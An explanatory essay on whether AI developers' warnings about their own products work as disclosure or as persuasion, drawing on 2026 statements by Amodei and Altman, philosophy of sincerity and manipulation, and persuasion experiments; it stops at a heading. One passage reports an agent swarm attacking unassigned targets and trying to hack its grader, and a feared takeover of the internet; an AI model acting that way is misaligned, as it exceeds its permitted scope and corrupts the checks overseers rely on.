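# When an AI developer's own risk warnings work as persuasion rather than disclosure

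## AI developers' public warnings and how the effects of messages are measured

AI developers, the companies that build and sell advanced AI models, often warn the public that their own products could cause serious harm. Such a warning works as disclosure when it gives people the information they need to judge a danger and act on it. It works as persuasion when it changes what people believe, feel or do about the company, its products or the laws that govern them. A warning can do both at once, even if it is entirely true.

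In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), called the leading American models dangerous and asked for regulation and for independent tests before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens with the question of what the two companies had to gain, which many people were asking by the end of that month.

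Amodei (2026) made the longest version of the case in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was speed, because since about that summer AI systems had been doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

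Amodei's remedy starts with outside evaluators working inside each leading developer with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this step at once. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Developers would continue training models throughout. Amodei added that coordinated pacing would provide more time without taking away developers' commercial advantage, which makes the plan easier for rivals to accept. Most of what Amodei asked for would therefore also leave Anthropic's market position unchanged.

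OpenAI was moving in the same direction. Euronews published *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) on 11 September. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed international standards, common measurements and a protocol for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead.

On 23 September Amodei and Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), also from the Associated Press, quotes Amodei as saying that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" and Altman as saying "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what a model can do, and to set common standards for testing. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that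 Altman told the council no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. Both men also praised what AI could do for people. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments could not ignore them "because they are right". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected both a pause and any new global structure to constrain AI.

Money is part of the explanation for these warnings, but an argument based on the timing of a share sale fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, at least for September. Anthropic was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. OpenAI had filed confidentially for one in June, but by mid-September Altman was calling a market debut "ill-advised", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026).

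In response to critics, Anthropic's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. But Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in ABC News that talk of unproven future threats puts the industry in a more comfortable position than talk of surveillance, hacking incidents, data centres or AI in war. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought that the companies were courting investors before their offerings and before the US midterm elections. *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), an abridged version of the story in Hürriyet Daily News, also reports his prediction that the largest developers would use safety to justify a "moat" against smaller competitors.

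Shoker and Rolfes inferred the companies' motives from the timing of the warnings and the companies' interests. Neither critic produced a document or an insider's account of why the companies spoke when they did. Their complaint that the warnings benefit the companies could hold even if the warnings are true, so it differs from President Trump's claim that talk of risks to humanity is a hoax designed to help China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objected that the company then winning the race should not get to set its speed.

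### From the 2023 statement to the June 2026 papers

Much of this argument dates from late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, as did other prominent figures in AI research.

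Within days, Griffin (2023) raised this suspicion in *The real reason companies are warning*, calling the statement something like "a reverse marketing campaign", since a product that could end the world must be a powerful one. Griffin also objected that the comparison with pandemics made the danger look like a natural event when it would come from the signatories' own choices, and that the talk of extinction drew attention away from the faults of systems already on sale. Shoker's 2026 objection is close to this last one. Griffin nonetheless described the danger as real.

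The 2023 sentence named no law, no test and no company that should act differently, so people who agreed on almost nothing else could sign it. By June 2026 the warnings had become more specific and the commercial setting had changed. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a paper on recursive self-improvement. According to Tom's Hardware, the paper put Claude's share of the code going into Anthropic's production software at more than 80%, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Outsiders could at least argue about that figure. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, on the prospect that each version of Claude might build the next without human involvement. OpenAI had described the same process as potentially dangerous in December 2025.

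Accounts differ on what Anthropic asked for. In the passage of the paper that Scientific American quotes, Anthropic says that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. In the headline of Nolan's (2026) report, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, the company "urges a global pause". Wanting the option to pause is much milder than urging a pause. Many people will have seen only the stronger version, so any effect on them came from that version.

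In the same weeks Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likened political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported that in one fortnight both companies had published papers warning that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools, and filed a confidential S-1, the registration document that a company must lodge with the US securities regulator before it sells shares. The timing is weak evidence of a plan, because when companies publish and release models often, these events will sometimes coincide by chance.

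The warnings continued after September. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed a training run.

### Five kinds of warning

AI companies' warnings range from small print to speeches to the UN Security Council, and these have little in common. Statements about extinction or catastrophe, such as the one-sentence statement of 2023, are addressed to everyone and concern the whole technology. Readers can't check such a statement when it is made, and it doesn't attribute the risk to any particular product.

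A developer may also announce that one model is too capable to release. Anthropic said this of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 on similar grounds in 2019. Such an announcement is narrower than a catastrophe statement and closer to advertising, because evidence that a model is dangerous also suggests that it is good. Outsiders have trouble testing the claim while the developer withholds the model.

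An incident report describes something that went wrong on a particular occasion, and investigators and the affected parties can confirm or dispute it. In the September essay, for example, Amodei acknowledged that events similar to the OpenAI swarm's attacks, though less severe, had also happened at Anthropic.

Notices to users are the most modest of the five and probably the most widely seen. OpenAI put a line under ChatGPT's text box warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. The notice concerns ordinary error, reaches people as they use the chatbot, and tells them to check its answers.

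The risk factors in a share prospectus are written for investors. US securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose the material risks, and investors can sue over omissions. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic's list ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when Meta went public, and that it included the chance that Anthropic's own technology could put humanity at risk. Lawyers write such lists to be long, so the length is weaker evidence of what the company believes than it would be in a voluntary essay.

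These differences limit how far evidence about one kind of message applies to another. An experiment on small print is not enough to determine how a chief executive's speech affects trust, and a finding about admitted accidents may not apply to forecasts of extinction.

### Measuring what a message does

To find out whether a warning changes minds, researchers run a randomised message experiment. They write two versions of a text that differ in one respect, such as a company statement with and without a risk warning, and randomly assign each participant to read one. All participants then answer the same questions, for example about their trust in the company or support for a law. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ beforehand only by chance, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the text. Opinion polls taken before and after a speech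 cannot isolate its effect, because other events in the same week may also change opinions.

Experimenters use different questionnaires, so they convert their results into a common unit, the effect size. The measure d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

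r is the correlation between the version a person read and their answer. With groups of equal size, r = d / √(d² + 4), so an r of 0.10 is about the same as a d of 0.20. If people rate their trust in a company from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, a d of 0.20 is a difference of four points between the groups' average ratings. A randomly chosen reader of the more effective version will then give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the two versions had the same effect.

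A meta-analysis pools many experiments on the same question and estimates the average effect. It can produce two different intervals, which readers often confuse. The 95% confidence interval is the range of plausible values for the average effect. The 95% prediction interval is the range in which the effect in the next similar study should fall.

An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Forty experiments, each with 400 participants, test whether adding a risk warning to a company's statement raises trust on the 100-point scale. On average it does, by 4 points. But the companies, the wording and the audiences vary, and so does the true effect, with a standard deviation of 5 points from study to study. Because there are forty studies, the average itself is precise, with a standard error (the margin of uncertainty around it) of about 0.85 points. The confidence interval is

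4 ± 1.96 × 0.85, or 2.3 to 5.7 points.

It lies wholly above zero, and a newspaper could fairly report that warnings raise trust on average. The prediction interval has to include the variation between studies as well:

4 ± 2.02 × √(5² + 0.85²), or −6.3 to 14.3 points.

For a company about to publish one warning, the relevant range is the prediction interval. In about one case in five, the warning's true effect would be to reduce trust in the company. Running four hundred experiments instead of forty would make the confidence interval much narrower but leave the prediction interval almost as wide, because the 5-point variation comes from differences among messages and audiences, which more experiments would not reduce.

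Real persuasion research gives results much like the invented example. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis compared two ways of writing a persuasive message, such as with or without humour, or as a story or not. The median of the 30 average effects was an r of about 0.10. The prediction intervals typically ran from −0.16 to 0.37, close to the invented example's range of about −0.15 to 0.34 when converted to r. In 28 of the 30 cases, the interval included both positive and negative values. The two exceptions were giving more evidence rather than less, and a sales technique that briefly confuses the listener before restating the offer.

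One of the 30 comparisons, between strong and weak appeals to a threat, is close to the subject of AI warnings. Across 48 studies, the stronger appeal was slightly more persuasive on average (r = 0.10, confidence interval 0.02 to 0.18). The prediction interval ran from −0.40 to 0.55, so choosing the more frightening text could work much better than choosing the milder one, or much worse.

Where O'Keefe and Hoeken had enough studies to check, specifying conditions such as the kind of audience or topic did not remove the variation. With one condition specified, 97% of the prediction intervals still included both positive and negative effects, and with two conditions 99% did. Only half of the 30 comparisons had enough data for even the one-condition check, so a condition that nobody has studied might still explain more of the variation.

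Their figures compare one message with another and don't measure whether either message works. If a blunt warning and a gentle one both shift readers' views by about the same large amount, the effect size between them will be close to zero. An experiment on how a developer should word a warning therefore cannot show what the public would think if the company had said nothing, unless some participants read no warning.

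## What separates disclosure from persuasion

Persuasion is an effect on the audience, and false statements can produce it as well as true ones. Disclosure depends on whether the content helps people judge a risk and act on it, so a false statement discloses nothing about the risk, and neither does a true one that the audience already knew or cannot use. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, cites a similar idea from Dennis Thompson, who wrote in 1993 that disclosure gives those affected "information they need to make their own decisions". An experiment can therefore show that a warning changed its readers' opinions without showing whether they learned anything they needed to know.

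A message can disclose, persuade, do both or do neither. A recall notice that leads drivers to return a faulty car does both, while a slogan that makes a brand feel safe only persuades. Disclosure can also leave opinions unchanged. *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019) describes a study in which journal reviewers rated papers no differently when the authors had reported conflicts of interest.

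The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished the act of warning from its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains that a speaker who warns someone may also frighten them, but whether they are frightened depends on how they react. Austin thought that even the act of warning requires the hearer to hear and understand it. By that standard, the 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's share prospectus warn only the people who read and understand them.

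Learning that a product is dangerous usually changes what people think of it, so most successful disclosure also persuades. Critics of an AI developer's warning therefore need to show more than that it was persuasive. They could argue, for example, that it changed opinions without helping people judge the danger, or that the company issued it for its own benefit.

### Truth, belief, motive and effect

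Four questions about a warning need separate answers: whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, why the speaker gave it, and how it affects the people who hear it.

Marsili writes in *Lying and Insincerity* that sincerity "is measured against the mind, not against the world". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and by chance the comrade is there. On the traditional definition of lying, the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. A politician who honestly but wrongly announces that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction has said something false without lying.

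A warning is sincere if the speaker believes it. Belief comes in degrees, and Marsili proposes calling a statement insincere when the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true. AI developers pass this test easily because they mostly warn about what *could* happen. An executive who puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in a thousand can sincerely say that we could lose control, and so can one who puts it at one in three. Listeners would want to respond very differently to those two estimates, so for such warnings it is more useful to know how likely the speaker thinks the harm is than whether the speaker is sincere.

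Marsili also discusses speakers who make a claim without checking it or having a view on whether it is true, perhaps because they want to impress. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such claims bullshit. A press officer who adds the word "existential" to a statement because it sounds serious would be an example.

A warning is strategic if the speaker chooses to give it, or chooses its timing or wording, for the advantage it brings. It may also be sincere, since people often have selfish reasons for saying what they believe. The effect on hearers doesn't determine whether a warning is sincere or strategic, since a lie may convince nobody and a sincere warning may sell subscriptions.

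Speakers can also mislead with true statements, which philosophers call paltering. In another example from the encyclopedia, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. An AI developer could palter by announcing that its model had copied itself to another computer but not mentioning that testers had told it to. The announcement would be true and the developer would believe it, but readers would get a false idea of what the model does unprompted.

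Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker who believes what they say but means to mislead is sincere. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief and Assertion*, they are not. *The Trouble with Being Sincere* (2020) also rejects the view that sincerity is simply believing what you say, because it faces persuasive counterexamples. Using "sincere" for belief alone is still useful here because it lets us describe a developer as sincere even when it misled people with a warning it believed.

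A warning may also be accused of being manipulative, but manipulation has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. A warning is not manipulative just because it frightens people. For example, graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new.

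The trickery accounts fit the complaints about AI developers best. Robert Noggle, for instance, counts it as manipulation to make someone pay too much attention to something less relevant to their decision. On that view, even a true warning about extinction could be manipulative if the speaker meant it to distract from harms that matter more to the decision. Griffin in 2023 and Shoker in 2026 both complained about such misplaced attention, although it is easier to show that attention shifted than that anyone intended the shift.

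### Four test cases

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into hospital networks. It tells hospitals which software is vulnerable and how to fix it, and the staff who write the notice only want the software fixed. Some hospitals then buy the model to look for more vulnerabilities. The warning was disclosure because hospitals could act on it, and it also worked as persuasion because it improved some hospitals' opinion of the product. It was sincere and not strategic, but an outsider who saw only the rise in sales could not have known that.

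Now suppose the sales department writes the same notice purely to bring in orders. The hospitals can close the same holes, so the notice discloses and persuades just as much as before. It is now strategic, but it is also sincere if the department believes it. Philosophers who define manipulation by hidden intentions might call the notice manipulative if the company posed as disinterested. Those who define it as giving people bad reasons would not, since the hospitals have a good reason to act. Hospitals that learn of the motive have little reason to doubt a notice they can check, but they have good reason to be less reassured by the company's silence on other risks, because a sales department would probably have kept quiet about a danger that put buyers off.

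A sincere warning can also be false. If a developer's testers misread their logs and announce that the model can break into hospital networks when it cannot, hospitals may spend a weekend shutting systems down. The warning has persuaded them and revealed what the developer believes, but it has disclosed nothing about the model. Many real warnings are harder to judge true or false because they concern probabilities. If a developer gives a 10% chance of a serious attack within a year and no attack occurs, the forecast may still have been right. Showing that it was wrong would take a long record of similar forecasts, or evidence that the developer's own data supported a different number.

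The last case is a warning that is true and sincere but too vague to act on. The one-sentence statement of 2023 comes close, assuming that extinction from AI is a real risk and that the signatories believed it was. An ordinary reader could not tell from it how large the risk was or what to do differently. If it changed that reader's view of AI companies or regulation, it persuaded while disclosing very little. It disclosed somewhat more to a legislator deciding whether to fund safety research, and the signatures showed everyone that the heads of leading developers would publicly endorse the claim.

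Vagueness can mislead as well. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that we expect people to be as informative as the conversation requires. Someone who asks where John is spending the summer and hears "Somewhere in Canada" will conclude that the speaker does not know exactly where. If a developer with detailed test results says only that AI poses serious risks, listeners may conclude that nobody knows anything more precise.

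Even a specific warning can fail. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, some that it came from someone who wanted a low one, and some that it was random. Others read a vague notice that its source "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and none of the four notices made a significant difference.

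### When advisers reveal their own interest

A natural remedy for strategic warnings is to make speakers disclose what they stand to gain. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in full. In it, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students played either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away, guessed its value, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

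The researchers varied how advisers were paid. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in one of these two groups were not told about this incentive, while those in the other were told in a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. Advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how far their advice departed from what they believed. The jars held $18.16 on average.

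| Average per jar | Shared interest | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

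Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers' suggestions exceeded their private estimates by $3.32 when their conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when it was disclosed. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this. Suggestions rose by $4.00, but the gap between the suggestions and the estimators' guesses widened by only about $2.50, an increase that was not statistically significant. Estimators' errors grew significantly, and their earnings fell, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

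Cain and colleagues proposed two explanations. Advisers who expect their audience to discount what they say may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel freer to mislead people who have been warned, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Most participants in the coin experiment undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought their estimates closer to the truth. As a result, estimators whose advisers had a hidden conflict of interest were about as accurate as those whose advisers shared their interests. Cain's dissertation therefore includes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser for all four, and advisers wrote out the disclosure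 by hand.

This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, by about $25,600 instead of $11,200. But the advisers' average suggestion rose from about $236,000 to $255,000, and estimators earned $0.87 a house instead of $1.37. Their guesses were also higher and more scattered with disclosure, though neither difference was significant on its own. The effect on advisers is the firmer finding, since disclosure significantly increased their exaggeration in both experiments.

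Robertson then tested online how people respond to advice, using photographs of jars and simulated advice set at the averages from the 2005 study. Participants' estimates differed from what unbiased advisers thought the jars held by an average of $4.85 when the conflict was hidden and $6.49 when it was disclosed. The disclosed group received worse advice by design, so this result confirms that people corrected too little but adds no new evidence about how advisers behave. People with no adviser missed the true value by $11.65 on average, which helps explain why estimators did not ignore the advice. Disclosure did improve participants' performance when they could also consult an unbiased adviser.

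Other experiments found that disclosure did no harm or helped. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013), advisers gave deceptive advice equally often with and without disclosure, and they did not find deception more acceptable once they had disclosed. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could raise or lower bias. Disclosure reminds advisers of the norms of their setting, so the result depends on whether those norms put clients or advisers first.

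Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, challenged several studies favourable to disclosure. In an experiment by Koch and Schmidt, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range and many gave figures outside it, so feedback after each round showed that they had lied. Church and Kuang let participants punish bad advisers, and the punishment never failed. Cain and Banker objected that real advisers are more often biased without knowing it, and that outsiders can seldom prove that particular advice was dishonest. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the objection is reasonable. Reputation may not solve the problem either. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied markets where advisers had reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse.

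The objection applies strongly to forecasts of AI catastrophe. Informed people disagree so widely about the danger that a developer could exaggerate greatly and still give a figure that some independent expert would defend. A developer could also exaggerate without noticing, though the experiments give only weak evidence that advisers came to believe their own inflated advice. In the coin study, advisers' private estimates were slightly higher when they had a conflict of interest, but the difference was not significant. In the house study, the private estimates hardly differed.

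None of these experiments involved a company warning about its own product. The advisers had one known incentive, to push estimates up, whereas an AI developer might gain from overstating a danger to some audiences and understating it to others. Cain also cautioned against concluding that disclosure generally backfires, and expected it to help experienced audiences, such as institutional investors, who know how much to discount the advice they get. The results suggest that a developer's admission of its commercial interest does not make its warning safe for the general public to take at face value.

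### Why persuasive success does not prove bad faith

People who distrust persuasive warnings often assume that honest arguments are less effective. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, used the experimental record to examine whether speakers who meet argument theorists' standards are less persuasive. These theorists expect a responsible speaker to state the conclusion clearly, support it and answer objections, and they want everyone involved to examine arguments closely.

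In persuasion studies, more explicit messages were on average slightly more persuasive. Messages with specific conclusions persuaded more people than messages with general ones. Naming sources also helped, although the sources in those studies were mostly good. Messages that raised objections and refuted them had a small advantage over messages that ignored them. A warning too vague to act on is therefore poor disclosure and, on average, slightly less persuasive.

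It follows that a warning's success is poor evidence against the speaker. The odds that a speaker acted in bad faith, once we learn that the warning worked, are

odds after = odds before × (chance of success if in bad faith / chance of success if in good faith).

Suppose a speaker is equally likely to be acting in good or bad faith, and that warnings succeed 60% of the time when made in bad faith and 50% of the time when made in good faith. Learning that a warning succeeded raises the probability of bad faith only from 50% to about 55%. If good conduct helps speakers persuade, as O'Keefe's evidence suggests, the two success rates will often be close, and we will learn little about a speaker's good faith from a warning's success.

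O'Keefe did not claim that good conduct always persuades or that dubious tactics never work. Speakers who mention an objection and leave it unanswered tend to persuade slightly less than speakers who never mention it. A developer that admits it has no good answer to an objection is being honest, but it may lose some support. Close scrutiny also increases the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones, so a speaker with a weak case has a reason to discourage scrutiny.

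The most serious objection to O'Keefe's argument is that speakers choose which objections to raise. They can manipulate an audience even with accurate information by selecting what to include, as the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation notes. A developer could refute the claim that AI risk is science fiction and never mention why it is building the technology at all. An experimenter would class that message as one that answers objections, and it might have the usual advantage. Even careful readers might miss the omission, because it is easier to examine the arguments on the page than the ones left out.

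O'Keefe's evidence therefore removes one reason for suspicion, but it does not show that any particular speaker argued fairly. A better check is to compare the objections a developer answers with the ones its informed critics press hardest. In 2026, the critics' main objections included Shoker's complaint that talk of future threats displaces talk of surveillance and data centres, and Karpf's complaint that the company winning the race should not set its speed.

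## Two-sided messages: the effect of raising objections and answering them

People who argue for something in public have to decide what to do about the case against it. They can leave it out, mention it, or mention it and reply. Persuasion researchers compare these choices in randomised experiments. Suppose the message argues for compulsory testing of AI models. The one-sided version gives only the case in favour:

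> Every advanced AI model should pass independent tests before release. Tests can reveal dangerous abilities while the developer still has time to fix them.

The nonrefutational two-sided version goes on to mention an objection and leaves it unanswered:

> Testing would, however, delay useful products.

The refutational two-sided version goes on to mention the same objection and replies to it:

> Some people object that testing would delay useful products. But a round of tests takes a few weeks, and withdrawing a dangerous model after an accident would take much longer.

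The refutational text contains an admission that an objection exists and another argument for testing, both of which the one-sided text lacks. Extra arguments may persuade people by themselves. Among the 30 message-design choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed, giving more evidence had the second-largest average effect (r = 0.225). Part of any advantage for refutational messages may therefore come from the added argument rather than from candour.

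### The pooled results

Early research suggested choosing between one-sided and two-sided messages according to the audience. Carl Hovland and colleagues published wartime research in 1949 in which a one-sided message about the war against Japan was more convincing to people who already agreed with it, and a two-sided message was more convincing to people who did not. Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found that differences between the messages explained the results of such studies better than the audience's starting opinion did. Experimenters had used the label "two-sided" both for texts that answered the objections they raised (refutational) and for texts that did not (nonrefutational). Refutational texts were more persuasive than one-sided ones, which were more persuasive than nonrefutational ones.

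Jackson and Allen had reported the same order in a 1987 meta-analysis, and Allen and colleagues tested it with a new experiment in *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990). They used 17 messages because a result from a single text may reflect some peculiarity of that text. The effects were consistent across the messages.

*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* summarises O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of two-sided messages. Refutational messages, which raise objections and answer them, were more persuasive than one-sided messages (average r = 0.08 across 42 studies), while nonrefutational messages, which leave the objections unanswered, were less persuasive than one-sided ones (average r = −0.05 across 65 studies). O'Keefe's explanation for the loss is that an unanswered objection gives the audience a reason to disagree.

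Both effects are small. A randomly chosen reader of a refutational message will be more favourable than a randomly chosen reader of its one-sided counterpart about 55% of the time. For a nonrefutational message, the figure is about 47%. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, raising objections and answering them would add about three points to the average rating, while raising them without answering them would subtract about two.

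O'Keefe also analyzed advertisements separately from messages on other topics. Outside advertising, refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages and made speakers more credible, while nonrefutational messages were less persuasive and made speakers no more credible. Advertisements that admitted a drawback without answering it were more credible than one-sided advertisements and about as persuasive. O'Keefe suggested that people expect advertisers to hide drawbacks, so an admission surprises them, and the gain in credibility roughly cancels the harm from the drawback.

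Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis, which covered only advertising, found better results for two-sided messages. On average, admitting a drawback made the source more credible and improved attitudes to the brand and intentions to buy. Hernandez, Costa Filho and Strano (2022), in *When transparency pays off*, draw on Eisend and later work to explain the limits of these benefits. Admitting something irrelevant may not make the advertiser any more believable, while admitting a fault in something buyers care about a lot can do more harm than the added credibility offsets. They therefore expected a drawback of moderate importance to work best.

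O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded Eisend's analysis from their own because it sometimes took several effect sizes from the same participants, for example when a study measured attitudes in two ways. Counting the same people more than once makes an average look more precise than it is.

O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed the 1999 data comparing one-sided and two-sided messages, which comprised 107 effect sizes from 20,111 participants. The average r was −0.002 (confidence interval −0.035 to 0.030), the closest to zero of all 30 comparisons. The 95% prediction interval ran from −0.277 to 0.273. This means that if a similar new study randomly paired readers of the two versions, the reader of the two-sided version might be more favourable in as few as 34 or as many as 66 of 100 pairs.

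An average of zero does not make it pointless to answer objections. The 107 effect sizes combine the 42 refutational and 65 nonrefutational comparisons, and the two averages cancel out:

(42 × 0.08 + 65 × (−0.05)) / 107 ≈ 0.001

Even so, whether a message answers the objections it raises explains only a little of the variation in effects. The width of the prediction interval implies that true effects differ between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.14 (a variance of 0.019). The gap of 0.13 between the refutational and nonrefutational averages accounts for about 0.004 of that variance, or a fifth. If the remaining variation is the same for both kinds of message, the prediction interval for refutational messages runs from about −0.17 to 0.33. Roughly one refutational message in four would then be less persuasive than its one-sided counterpart, and one nonrefutational message in three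 would be more persuasive. Always answering objections should therefore help a press officer on average, but it could easily be the wrong choice for any one statement.

This is hard to reconcile with the consistent results Allen and colleagues found across their 17 messages. The findings may differ because a single team tested all 17 messages in the same way, whereas the 107 comparisons came from many teams with different topics, audiences and methods.

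### Admitting a drawback to sceptical buyers

A single experiment can rarely detect an average effect this small. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated that a study needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an r of 0.10. An r of 0.08 requires about 1,200. The sidedness studies averaged 188 participants. Newer experiments are more informative when they look for larger effects in particular audiences, as Hernandez and colleagues did with people who distrust advertising.

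In the first of their three experiments, 140 business students in southern Brazil saw an advertisement for a cable television service that few knew. The one-sided headline was "We have the best price in the market". The two-sided headline made the same claim after admitting that other services had more high-definition channels. Students in an earlier test had ranked the number of such channels fifth in importance among a cable service's features. Participants also answered nine questions about how far they believed advertising in general, which gave each a scepticism score from 1 to 7.

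More sceptical students believed the one-sided advertisement less, but scepticism made no difference to how far students believed the two-sided one. The admission significantly raised credibility among students who scored above 4.57 on scepticism, about 65% of the sample, and raised intentions to buy among the 39% who scored above 5.34. At those thresholds the gains were about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

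Most researchers explain such results with an idea from the psychologist Harold Kelley. When someone praises a car, we tend to assume the car is good. Once we learn that the speaker is trying to sell it, we have another explanation for the praise and discount it. The wish to sell explains much less well why a seller would admit a flaw, so the admission makes the rest of the message more believable. Hernandez and colleagues add that sceptical people tend to know more about sales tactics, which helps them tell a fair tactic from a misleading one.

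They concluded that transparency persuades sceptics and does no harm with other consumers. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because an experiment with 140 participants could easily have missed a modest negative effect. Their regression implies that the admission lowered intentions to buy by about 0.2 points among students one standard deviation below the average in scepticism, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

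The researchers' second experiment also showed that an admission can affect opinions of features it does not mention. They gave 116 engineering students a made-up magazine article that ranked lightness near the bottom of a list of winter jacket features. The students then saw an advertisement that promised the warmest jacket, with or without an admission that it was not light. The admission lowered their average rating of the jacket's lightness from 4.95 to 3.25, and of the fabric's flexibility, which the advertisement did not mention, from 5.13 to 4.32. Presumably the students inferred that a heavy jacket would be stiff. Similarly, a developer that admits its model can be talked into breaking rules may lead customers to doubt the model's accuracy, whether or not accuracy is a problem.

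Mentioning small faults may sometimes help a product even when the audience is not sceptical. Snyder (2011) describes research at Stanford and Tel Aviv University on a "blemishing effect", in which a little mildly negative information strengthened consumers' good impression of a product.

These results come from experiments on ordinary goods with minor faults. Hernandez and colleagues chose unfamiliar brands and drawbacks of moderate importance, whereas some AI developers are household names and some of their warnings are about human extinction. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes than about that of a warning of extinction.

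### Readers who already disagree

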